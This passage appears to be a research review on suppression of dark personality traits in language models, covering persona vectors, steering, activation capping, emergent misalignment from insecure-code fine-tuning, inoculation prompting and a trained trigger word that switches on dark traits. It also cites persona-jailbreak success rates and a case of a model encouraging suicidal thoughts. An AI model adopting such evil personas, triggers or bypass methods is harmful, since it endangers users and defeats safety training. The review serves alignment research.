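When a trait is elicited from a model, the rise in its questionnaire score carries over to some of its writing, at least in tone. There is much less reason to think that the suppression questionnaires measure when no trait is being elicited carries over to ordinary behaviour.

### Users who describe their own manipulation

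Researchers can also study a model's behaviour without asking it about itself. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to users with dark traits. They used items from the Short Dark Triad to write 64 scenarios, each at three levels of severity, for a total of 192 prompts. In each prompt, a user describes something they have done to a relative, friend, partner, colleague or stranger and asks for approval. GPT-4o sorted the replies of four models into four categories.

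Of the 768 replies, 90.4% were corrective, meaning they challenged the user's bad behaviour, 5.1% were ambivalent, 3.8% were reinforcing and 0.8% were refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never reinforced the behaviour and GPT-5 rarely did. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B reinforced it more often, mainly when it was mild. Qwen corrected every user at high severity but reinforced the behaviour in 23.4% of low-severity cases.

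In one mild case, a user tells their parents about a brother's financial risks and a sister's impulsive spending, and thinks it natural that the parents trust the user more. Qwen called this "healthy and mature", whereas Claude questioned the user's claim to be a neutral observer. Qwen wasn't obviously wrong, since the user says they don't exaggerate. GPT-5 also began by agreeing that honesty was natural, but the judge classed its reply as corrective because it went on to suggest fairer ways of speaking. In a check of 55 replies, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 82.7%, so small differences between models mean little, though Qwen's 23.4% is harder to attribute to judging errors.

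Warmth would improve a model's score on a questionnaire, but it may also contribute to reinforcement. Among the corrective replies, Llama's scored 8.4 times as high as Claude's on a classifier's measure of caring, and Claude's showed more disapproval than caring. Four models are too few to establish a link, but the pattern fits the concern that an assistant can be too agreeable.

Henestrosa and colleagues tested how models judge manipulative behaviour, not whether they would engage in it. A model that corrects a manipulative user may still be manipulative itself, just as a manipulative person may disapprove of manipulation in others. Another test could ask the same models to write the user's next message to the parents, and have human raters check whether it slants the facts against the brother and sister.

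## What does post-training change inside the model?

A model can score low on a trait because it has lost the trait or because it just doesn't show it. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If post-training deletes cruelty, the activations should contain little trace of it. In practice the trace survives, but a model can represent cruelty without tending to be cruel.

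### Activations and directions

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but for every token it computes temporary numbers, called activations. Most of the research here uses the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes through all of the model's layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to its values without changing its length. The list has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Soligo (2025) uses as an example.

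A list of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a direction is a way to move through that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store many concepts as directions, so pushing the activations along one of them makes the model more likely to express that concept. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tested this on the Big Five personality traits in 14 models. The models' expression of each trait increased roughly linearly with the strength of the push, with little loss of fluency.

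### How to find a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced the persona-vector method for chat models in 2025. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it, the researcher writes two opposite prompts, one that brings out a trait such as evil and one that discourages it, and collects the model's answers under both. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended persona and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that score too low on either. The persona vector v is the average activation over the remaining evil answers minus the average over the harmless ones, at one chosen layer:

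v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

To monitor the trait, the researcher calculates how far a new activation h lies along this direction, which is h · v/‖v‖. To change the trait, the researcher steers the model by adding some of the vector to every new activation:

h ← h + cμ v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c is the strength of the push. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added μ to the original formula so that the same c would give the same relative push in different models.

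Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. The evil answers average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Projected onto this direction, the harmless average is at 1.4 and the evil average at 6.4. A new answer with activation (2, 3) is at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, a little under halfway from harmless to evil. With μ = 4 and c = 0.5, steering adds 0.5 × 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and moves the answer to 5.6. Ablation instead removes the direction altogether. Subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the original activation leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which is at 0.

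The vector captures every average difference between the two sets of answers, and evil answers may also contain more swearing or more fiction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by having a chat model read the same answer twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations could only reflect who the model took to be speaking. The directions he found in four unrelated subject areas overlapped far more than chance would predict, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

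Steering can also strengthen a trait without any instruction. Blas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write an essay about *Finding Nemo* and added a vector for sadism partway through. Nemo's anxious father became a manipulator who enjoyed his captives' fear. In 11 of the 14 models, steering changed the Big Five traits in open-ended answers more than an established prompting method did. These results weaken the explanation that chat models express a trait strongly only because they are told to. But the vector might work by making the model treat the speaker as a sadist, which would be another way of assigning a role.

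### Which training stage turns the traits down

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors could steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

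The researchers then steered the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The evil and sycophancy vectors had less effect after preference tuning, and reinforcement learning changed little. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses it, mostly through preference tuning.

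This conclusion is based on the steered score minus the unsteered score, which is an elicited rise with a vector in place of a prompt. This difference can fall because the model has become harder to steer or because its unsteered score has risen. The second may have happened for sycophancy, since sycophantic agreement rose sharply in this model after preference tuning. If the unsteered score rose from 20 to 45 and the steered score from 80 to 85 (invented numbers), the effect of steering would fall from 60 to 40 even though the model became more sycophantic. The evil result is less likely to have this problem, because an assistant's unsteered evil score is presumably close to zero.

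Preference tuning was also the stage at which OLMo 3.1 became worse at playing immoral characters. In the Llama 2 sequence, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning had already produced nearly all of the fall in dark-trait scores. Supervised fine-tuning may be enough to change which answer a model gives by default, while preference tuning may make the other answers harder to elicit. This is a guess, because nobody has taken both measurements on one sequence of models.

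### How preference tuning avoids toxic text

An older experiment shows one way in which preference tuning could turn a behaviour down without deleting it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied insults and swearing in GPT-2 Medium, a small early model. Each layer of such a model contains thousands of units called neurons. Neuron i has a key kᵢ, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream x:

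update = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The function σ is close to zero when the residual stream doesn't match the key. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then looked for neurons whose values pointed the same way as the classifier. These values made insults and obscenities more likely as the next word.

The researchers then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. DPO hardly changed the weights of the toxic neurons or any other part of the model. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, which made these neurons less active. When the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458.

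Suppose the dot product x · k of a neuron's input x and its key k is 3 before DPO and 0.4 afterwards. Multiplying the key by ten raises it to 4, and the neuron is active again.

The recovery shows that the toxic vocabulary was still available, but it doesn't prove that DPO worked by bypassing those neurons. Enlarging the keys of seven toxic neurons might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, including the original. If it raised the original's score from 0.453 to, say, 0.70, the DPO model's return to 0.458 would only mean that the increase from enlarging the keys happened to offset the decrease from DPO.

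Later work found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the toxic neurons in several pretrained models to their post-DPO activity levels and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must come from other neurons. The result is consistent with the general picture of many small changes, but it contradicts the claim that preference tuning works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons.

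### Where the default assistant sits among other characters

Lu and colleagues mapped a much wider range of characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. Under each prompt, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they see people who take credit for others' work. A judge removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

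The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the consultant's end. On the next nine directions it was somewhere in the middle.

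The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of all the role vectors, and it runs close to this main direction. In Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" are at the assistant's end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" are at the other. The roles least like the assistant include the narcissist and the fool in both Gemma and Llama, and also the poet in Gemma. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant. So the axis mainly separates a sober professional from other characters, both bad and harmless. This fits the TRAIT results, in which post-training lowered extraversion along with the dark traits.

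Much of this structure seems to predate post-training. When the researchers ran the chat model's answers through the base version of Gemma, they found nearly identical main directions. This is limited evidence, because both versions processed the same text, and any competent language model would represent a ghost's answers differently from a consultant's. A steering experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers added the chat model's axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned more agreeable traits. The assistant appears to derive largely from helpful human characters that the base model could already produce, with the idea of being an AI added later.

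Features that seem new in a chat model need careful checking, because post-training may only have strengthened them. A crosscoder, one tool for comparing two models, learns a single list of features for both and records how strongly each model uses each one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that crosscoders are trained to describe a model with few features at a time, which can lead them to record a feature as absent from the base model when it is only weaker there.

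### Drift and activation capping

To find out when models leave the assistant's end of the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near that end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. They moved furthest when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on their own processes, asked what their existence felt like, or requested a particular literary voice.

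The model's position depended mostly on the latest message, not on a gradual loss of character as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the position changed from the previous reply. A practical request might therefore bring the model back to its usual character quickly.

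The researchers gave Qwen and the other models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The closer the first answer was to the assistant, the fewer harmful answers followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. The role also mattered, as models playing a demon answered harmful questions more often than models playing an angel.

Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far. At chosen layers, it applies

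h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 3 and an activation is at 1, the minimum is −2 and the formula adds 2v, which moves the activation to 3. An activation at 5 stays where it is. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers, which is roughly where the default assistant's average answer falls.

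They tested capping on prompts that ask the model to play a persona willing to give harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also reduced the harm in the conversation in which Llama had begun encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

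After a 60% cut from those starting rates, 26% to 35% of the attempts would still succeed. The researchers also chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the trade-off might be slightly worse on new ones. None of the four tests measures fiction writing, and a model that can't move far from a consultant persona would probably write poor villains.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The Assistant Axis measures distance from one good character, whereas *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes something closer to a bad one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few active features from a list of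 2.1 million. It learned these features from text of the kind GPT-4o saw in pretraining.

They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then added each feature to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most malicious answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They worked out what these ten features represented only after selecting them, by looking at the text that activated them.

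The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples of the text that activates it, including wartime airmen laughing about firing on a crowd and a fan fiction character scheming to force a marriage. In chats, the feature activates on prompts that tell the model to become a character without rules. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or mockery.

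Raising the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, closer to the shouting Maeve than to a skilled manipulator. Lowering the feature almost eliminated malicious answers from the model fine-tuned on insecure code, and reduced them less in the model fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Raising one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Lowering another in a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B cut misaligned answers to about 1%. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant from their descriptions caused misalignment when raised, so a feature's label doesn't reliably show what it does. Steering randomly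 chosen features almost never caused misalignment, so the effect is unlikely to be simply a result of damaging the model.

The original GPT-4o had been through post-training, but it still gave malicious answers when the researchers increased the activity of one feature. Post-training had therefore left the toxic persona usable. These experiments don't measure how much post-training had suppressed the persona, because they compare a normal chat model with a corrupted one. Measuring the suppression would require comparing the feature's activity in the base model and the chat model on equivalent prompts.

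### When removing "evil" makes a model worse

In all of these studies, adding a bad direction made the model behave worse, and reducing it made the model behave better. Soligo found that removing a "misalignment" direction from a corrupted model improved its behaviour. Nadaf removed his reckless-speaker directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Adding the directions to the model without this fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

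In *Intrinsic Guardrails* (ICML 2026), Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and traits such as evil and sycophancy. The relations among these directions were highly stable between aligned models and corrupted versions of them. Removing the "evil" direction, or a more general one for good and bad social qualities, raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying either one lowered it below 3%. Directions taken from the chat model before it was corrupted also worked on the corrupted versions.

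One possible explanation is that zero isn't a neutral position. Removing a direction moves every activation to 0 along it. If "amplify" means multiplying whatever is already there, the result depends on which side of zero the model starts on. Take a model at −1 or +1 on a scale where higher means more evil:

| Starting position | After removal | After tripling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 (more evil) | −3 (less evil) |
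| +1 | 0 (less evil) | +3 (more evil) |

The upper row matches Aneja and colleagues' result and the lower row matches Soligo's. A corrupted model could easily be in the upper row, because most of its answers are often still acceptable. In Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuned models, for example, at least 65% of answers were not misaligned. Two vectors extracted differently can also place the same model on opposite sides of zero.

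If "amplify" instead means adding a fixed amount of the evil direction, this explanation fails, and the model may be using the direction to detect harmful answers. To avoid cruel answers, a model has to recognise them. Removing the direction would make that harder and strengthening it would make it easier, which fits the word "guardrails". But detection alone doesn't explain why raising the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o behave worse, unless models represent "this text is evil" separately from "the speaker is evil".

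Both explanations are conjectures, but a simple experiment could distinguish them. A researcher would measure where the corrupted model starts along the direction, then shift it by the same fixed amount each way. If shifting it toward evil still improved the answers, the detector explanation would be the better one.

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Because the directions are stable, the relations among traits may survive this fine-tuning. If they do, the damage is probably in how the model uses those relations.

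### What a surviving direction proves

A model needs some representation of cruelty to refuse a cruel request, moderate a forum or summarise *Othello*. Finding a direction for cruelty in a chat model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is disposed to be cruel. A model with no such direction would be less safe in one respect, because it couldn't tell a cruel remark from a harmless one. Stable relations among traits, such as those that Geng and colleagues compared with human ratings, are also not evidence of a disposition by themselves.

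Successful steering is stronger evidence that a model can still express a trait. A persona vector for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is a list of 5,120 numbers, far too few to teach a model how to threaten or deceive someone. If adding the vector produces fluent threats, the model already had the rest of what it needed to write them. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that the trait is gone, in which only retraining could bring it back. The model may still lack the trait in the sense that a novelist can write a threat without being a threatening person.

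Steering can also produce activations that no prompt would. OpenAI notes that responses steered strongly enough to be malicious are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. A disposition should show up in the activations that ordinary use produces. Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations come closest to that kind of evidence, because the simulated users hadn't asked for a different character. But the researchers measured distance from the assistant character, and a model can move away from that character without becoming cruel.

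A better measure would be c*, the smallest steering strength at which the model's trait score passes 0.5. If c* for evil is 0.1 in a base model and 0.3 in its chat version, post-training has made the trait three times as hard to bring out. The same comparison for a harmless trait such as humour would show whether the chat model had become harder to steer in general. If c* for humour also tripled, the change would not be specific to evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version of the steering formula suits this test because it expresses steering strength as a fraction of the model's activation size.

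Until someone runs that test, the internal evidence suggests that a model with a low score on a trait can still act it out, but it leaves open whether the model is still inclined to. For open models the ability alone matters a good deal, because anyone who can download the weights can also add the trait vector.

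## How easily does further fine-tuning bring the traits back?

A small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to bring a trait back, even when the training examples have no obvious connection to it. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the trait can then appear in every conversation without being prompted, whereas adding a trait vector changes a model only while the vector is being added.

### Flawed code and praise for dictators

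Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. As Nadaf describes it, they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. By this measure, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions.

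Training on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course produced far less broad misalignment, so the flaws alone were not the cause. The new context changed what the code suggested about its writer, which fits the persona selection view. Suppose a malicious assistant inserts a flaw half the time and a helpful one does so 1% of the time. Each flawed example would then multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50, and three would raise them from 1:10,000 to 12.5:1. For a security course, both assistants would supply the flawed code, so the odds would not change.

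But this reasoning implies that nearly every answer should be malicious after 6,000 such examples, and at most a fifth were. Either examples this similar must count for far less than independent evidence, or the model may partly settle on a narrower explanation, such as an assistant that is careless only about code.

### How far the effect replicates

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models above 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be more severely affected (a correlation of 0.67). Models finished learning the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases.

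Size alone can't explain the results, because Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 27.7% misaligned answers after one harmful fine-tuning. When he used the original code data, the rates were much lower, and the contrast between the insecure code and the educational version, which presents the code as material for a security course, disappeared. His models gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

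Harmless training data can also bring the traits back. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training it to express popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives ill intent behind the odd answers. The model may instead be moving away from the assistant character in general, since Lu and colleagues found that the roles least like the assistant include the poet as well as the narcissist.

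The rates also depend heavily on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies reuse the original method, whose results vary with the few questions asked, the choice of judge and the thresholds. The method can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight open models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways.

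The effect is therefore real, but its size in any particular model is hard to predict. A misalignment rate also can't be read as a trait score, because an answer that recommends a crime might reflect callousness, recklessness or confusion.

### Training on questionnaire answers

A more direct test trains models on the traits themselves. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* first tested 318 people, using the Short Dark Triad, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas, a game that rewards lying, and several tasks on risk and strategy. The study then used a form of regression that drops weak predictors to try to predict each person's dark traits from their other results.

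The best predictor overall was affective dissonance, meaning inappropriate feelings, such as pleasure, at other people's suffering. The predictions explained 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. For narcissism the figure was −9%, so guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven chat models (four from OpenAI, two from Google, and Llama 3.3 70B) on the answers that a person with extreme dark traits would give to other questionnaires. The training sets had 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, and a fourth set combined all three. For the OpenAI models, they had to drop 20 psychopathy items that broke the company's usage rules. They trained "light" versions on the opposite answers. The table shows averages over the seven models, with the dark versions labelled by their training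 set.

| Measure | Unmodified | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism score (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy score (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Accepts harm that isn't justified by its results | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
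| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Self-serving lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Honest answers that help someone else, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 2.31 |

The dark versions also gave answers expressing more pleasure at other people's pain. The changes therefore extend beyond the trait questionnaire to decisions about harm and lying, which the training answers did not explicitly mention.

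The researchers think the models' profiles mirror the human ones. For example, the narcissistic models lied most, and lying was among the predictors of narcissism in people. But the analysis behind that human result couldn't predict narcissism at all, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

They also speculate that psychopathy scores rose most because safety training had suppressed psychopathy most. A simpler explanation is that psychopathy started lowest and had the most room to rise. In the combined version, it rose 50% of the way from its starting score to the top of the scale, compared with 56% for Machiavellianism and 47% for narcissism.

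### How much is answering style?

A model might score higher after this training only because it has learned a particular way of answering questionnaires, most obviously by agreeing with the items. To avoid teaching it to agree, the researchers made half of the training answers "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree". Even if a stronger habit of agreeing had caused the combined version's whole rise of 1.26 points in Machiavellianism, it would explain only 0.42 of the 1.11 points in narcissism and 0.70 of the 1.41 in psychopathy, because those two scales include reversed items, where agreeing lowers the score.

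The researchers stress that the Short Dark Triad shares no items with the training sets, but some of its items are close paraphrases. The narcissism training set includes statements about being embarrassed by compliments and enjoying being the centre of attention, and the Short Dark Triad has items on both. Part of the rise could therefore reflect similar wording. Every dark version also scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained on narcissism or psychopathy, so the models may have learned to describe themselves as generally bad rather than to express a specific trait.

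The moral dilemmas are a better test because they don't ask for a self-description. Let A be the share of harmful actions a model rejects when the harm isn't justified by its results, and B the share it rejects when the harm serves a greater good. Psychologists who use such pairs separate two motives:

U = A − B

D = B / (1 − U)

U measures sensitivity to consequences and D measures reluctance to harm as such. Based on the averages in the table, the unmodified models have U = 0.777 − 0.504 = 0.27 and D = 0.504/0.727 = 0.69, while the combined dark version has U = 0.28 and D = 0.39. Training therefore left the models about as sensitive to consequences as before but much less reluctant to cause harm, which is closer to callousness than to cold calculation. However, a habit of saying yes to any proposed action would produce the same figures. Adding dilemmas in which the harmless choice requires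 a yes would distinguish this habit from callousness.

All of these tests required a number or a choice between two options. The fine-tuned models had overfitted to the short answers in their training data and were poor at following instructions, so we can infer little from the results about how they would treat a user in a real conversation. The training data also included a system prompt that described the model as simulating personality profiles for research, so the models may have learned to play a role, much as they do when prompted to.

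### Inoculation prompting

The system prompt used in fine-tuning can change what a model learns from the same answers. In inoculation prompting, researchers train the model with a prompt that calls for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt for testing. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, with a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they tested it without that prompt, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

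They then used the method against emergent misalignment in three settings: insecure code, cheating on tasks to earn a reward, and unpopular tastes. In all three, training with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced misaligned answers after the prompt was removed. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

Their explanation is that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. If the model currently gives a token probability p, one training step pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to

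1 − p

If a malicious reply has a probability of 0.02 under a neutral prompt, fine-tuning on it gives a push of 0.98. If the evil-assistant prompt has already raised that probability to 0.80, the push is only 0.20. On the persona selection view, the prompt also explains why the reply is malicious, so the reply is no longer evidence about the ordinary assistant. Mentioning a security course in the original experiment's prompts would have worked the same way.

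Two further experiments support this account. For insecure code, an inoculation prompt worked when it described the flaws, but a similar prompt that left them out did not. The researchers also taught Qwen 2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish. A matching association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation is incomplete.

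Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. Other system prompts readily brought the misaligned answers back, including one that only described the kind of code the model writes. Training can also tie a persona to an arbitrary trigger, such as a meaningless string in the user's message.

### A word that switches the traits on

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, built a model whose dark traits depend on a single word. They added this word, a tag meaning roughly "quarantine", to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained the model on synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave when the tag is present and behave well otherwise. They then trained it as a chat model and fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice,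 with the tag in the system prompt.

Without the tag, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. With the tag, the midtrained model's rates rose to about the same level as the comparison model's under the same prompt.

On TRAIT, the scenario test by Lee and colleagues, the model scored low on all three dark traits without the tag and near the top of the scale with it. The tag also lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness, raised neuroticism and extraversion, and barely changed openness. So a model can look good on a careful personality test, with no suspicious answers, and still show almost the opposite profile when one word is added to the prompt. This is a clearer case of prompt-dependent suppression than most experiments offer, because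 the researchers know what they trained the model to do and when.

Someone who didn't know the word could still have found part of the behaviour, because similar words had a weaker effect:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Dangerous advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine, as an ordinary word | 51% | 37% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |

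Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, all four prompts gave misalignment rates of 0% to 2%, so the fine-tuning created the behaviour rather than the prompts merely revealing something the chat model already did. A comparison with harmless midtraining supports this. In one version, the documents taught the model only that the tag means relating every question to baking, yet after fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the tag raised that model's misalignment to a similar level. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did more than the topic of the documents to tie the bad behaviour to the tag.

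The rise in dark-trait scores may instead have come from the documents, which associated the tag with deception and abuse. Running TRAIT with the tag on the same model before it was fine-tuned on the dangerous advice would show how much of the rise came from the documents.

### Revealing an old disposition or installing a new one

Those who think fine-tuning reveals a hidden disposition can argue as one would about a persona vector: 36 questionnaire answers are far too few to teach a model what a manipulative person is like, so it must already have known. The toxic persona feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o fits this argument. So does a result from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. A model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Activations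 from the pretrained model predicted this too, so part of the pattern predates post-training. (Some questions may simply invite bad answers more than others, which any competent model could represent.)

As with steering, this is evidence that the model can express the traits, not that it was inclined to. GPT-4.1 already knew Spanish, and in an experiment by Tan and colleagues, fine-tuning it on maths answers made it speak Spanish in unrelated conversations. That doesn't show that it had a suppressed tendency to speak Spanish. The training turned an existing ability into a new default, and fine-tuning on 36 dark answers could do the same with manipulativeness.

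Fine-tuning moved the Dark Triad models about as readily toward dark traits as toward light ones. If post-training were holding back a dark disposition, dark training should have moved them much more easily than light training did. The four dark versions averaged 3.74 over the three traits and the light versions 1.89. Taking the unmodified average as 2.51, the mean of the three trait scores, dark training covered 49% of the distance to the top of the scale and light training 41% of the distance to the bottom. The paper gives the unmodified average as 2.73, which would make the figures 44% and 49%.

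Nadaf's measurements of the first training step also count against the idea that fine-tuning simply releases a suppressed persona. For questions unrelated to the training data, he calculated how much the step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code had a stronger effect than the same code from the security course, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. After he adjusted for step size, ordinary, harmless chat data pushed in the misaligned direction slightly more than the insecure code did. A small early shift towards misaligned answers is therefore not evidence that bad data has activated a hidden persona. He also extracted his persona directions from a model that had already been through post-training, so his results don't show whether pretraining or post-training created them.

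The missing control is a true base model. The Dark Triad study calls its unmodified models "base models", but they are all chat models, so its results can't separate what pretraining left behind from what post-training changed. A researcher could fine-tune a base model and its chat version on the same dark answers and on the same light ones, then count the examples n that each needs to move its score by a fixed amount. The useful quantity is

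R = [n(chat, dark) / n(chat, light)] ÷ [n(base, dark) / n(base, light)]

If the chat model needs 60 dark examples or 20 light ones, while the base model needs 30 of either, then R is 3. Post-training has made dark traits three times as hard to teach relative to light ones. A value near 1 would mean that post-training had changed the default without making dark traits disproportionately hard to teach. The comparison needs the light examples because a chat model may learn any questionnaire answer faster than a base model does.

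To show that a trait had survived as a disposition, even this experiment would need a third model that had never acquired the trait, so that researchers could test whether the chat model relearns it faster than the third model learns it. Any model that can read a novel has been trained on text about manipulative people, so the comparison would probably need a narrower trait, or an invented one that the researchers had first taught to one model and then trained away.

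## Can training make the suppression more robust?

Fine-tuning on a few dozen questionnaire answers can raise a chat model's dark-trait scores, and fine-tuning on the opposite answers can lower them, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the suppression is more robust. Suppression is robust if the trait stays hard to bring out by instructing the model, steering its activations or fine-tuning it again. Training therefore has to keep the score low under a prompt that invites the trait, T(chat, p), as well as under the default prompt, T(chat, p0).

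### Training on good questionnaire answers

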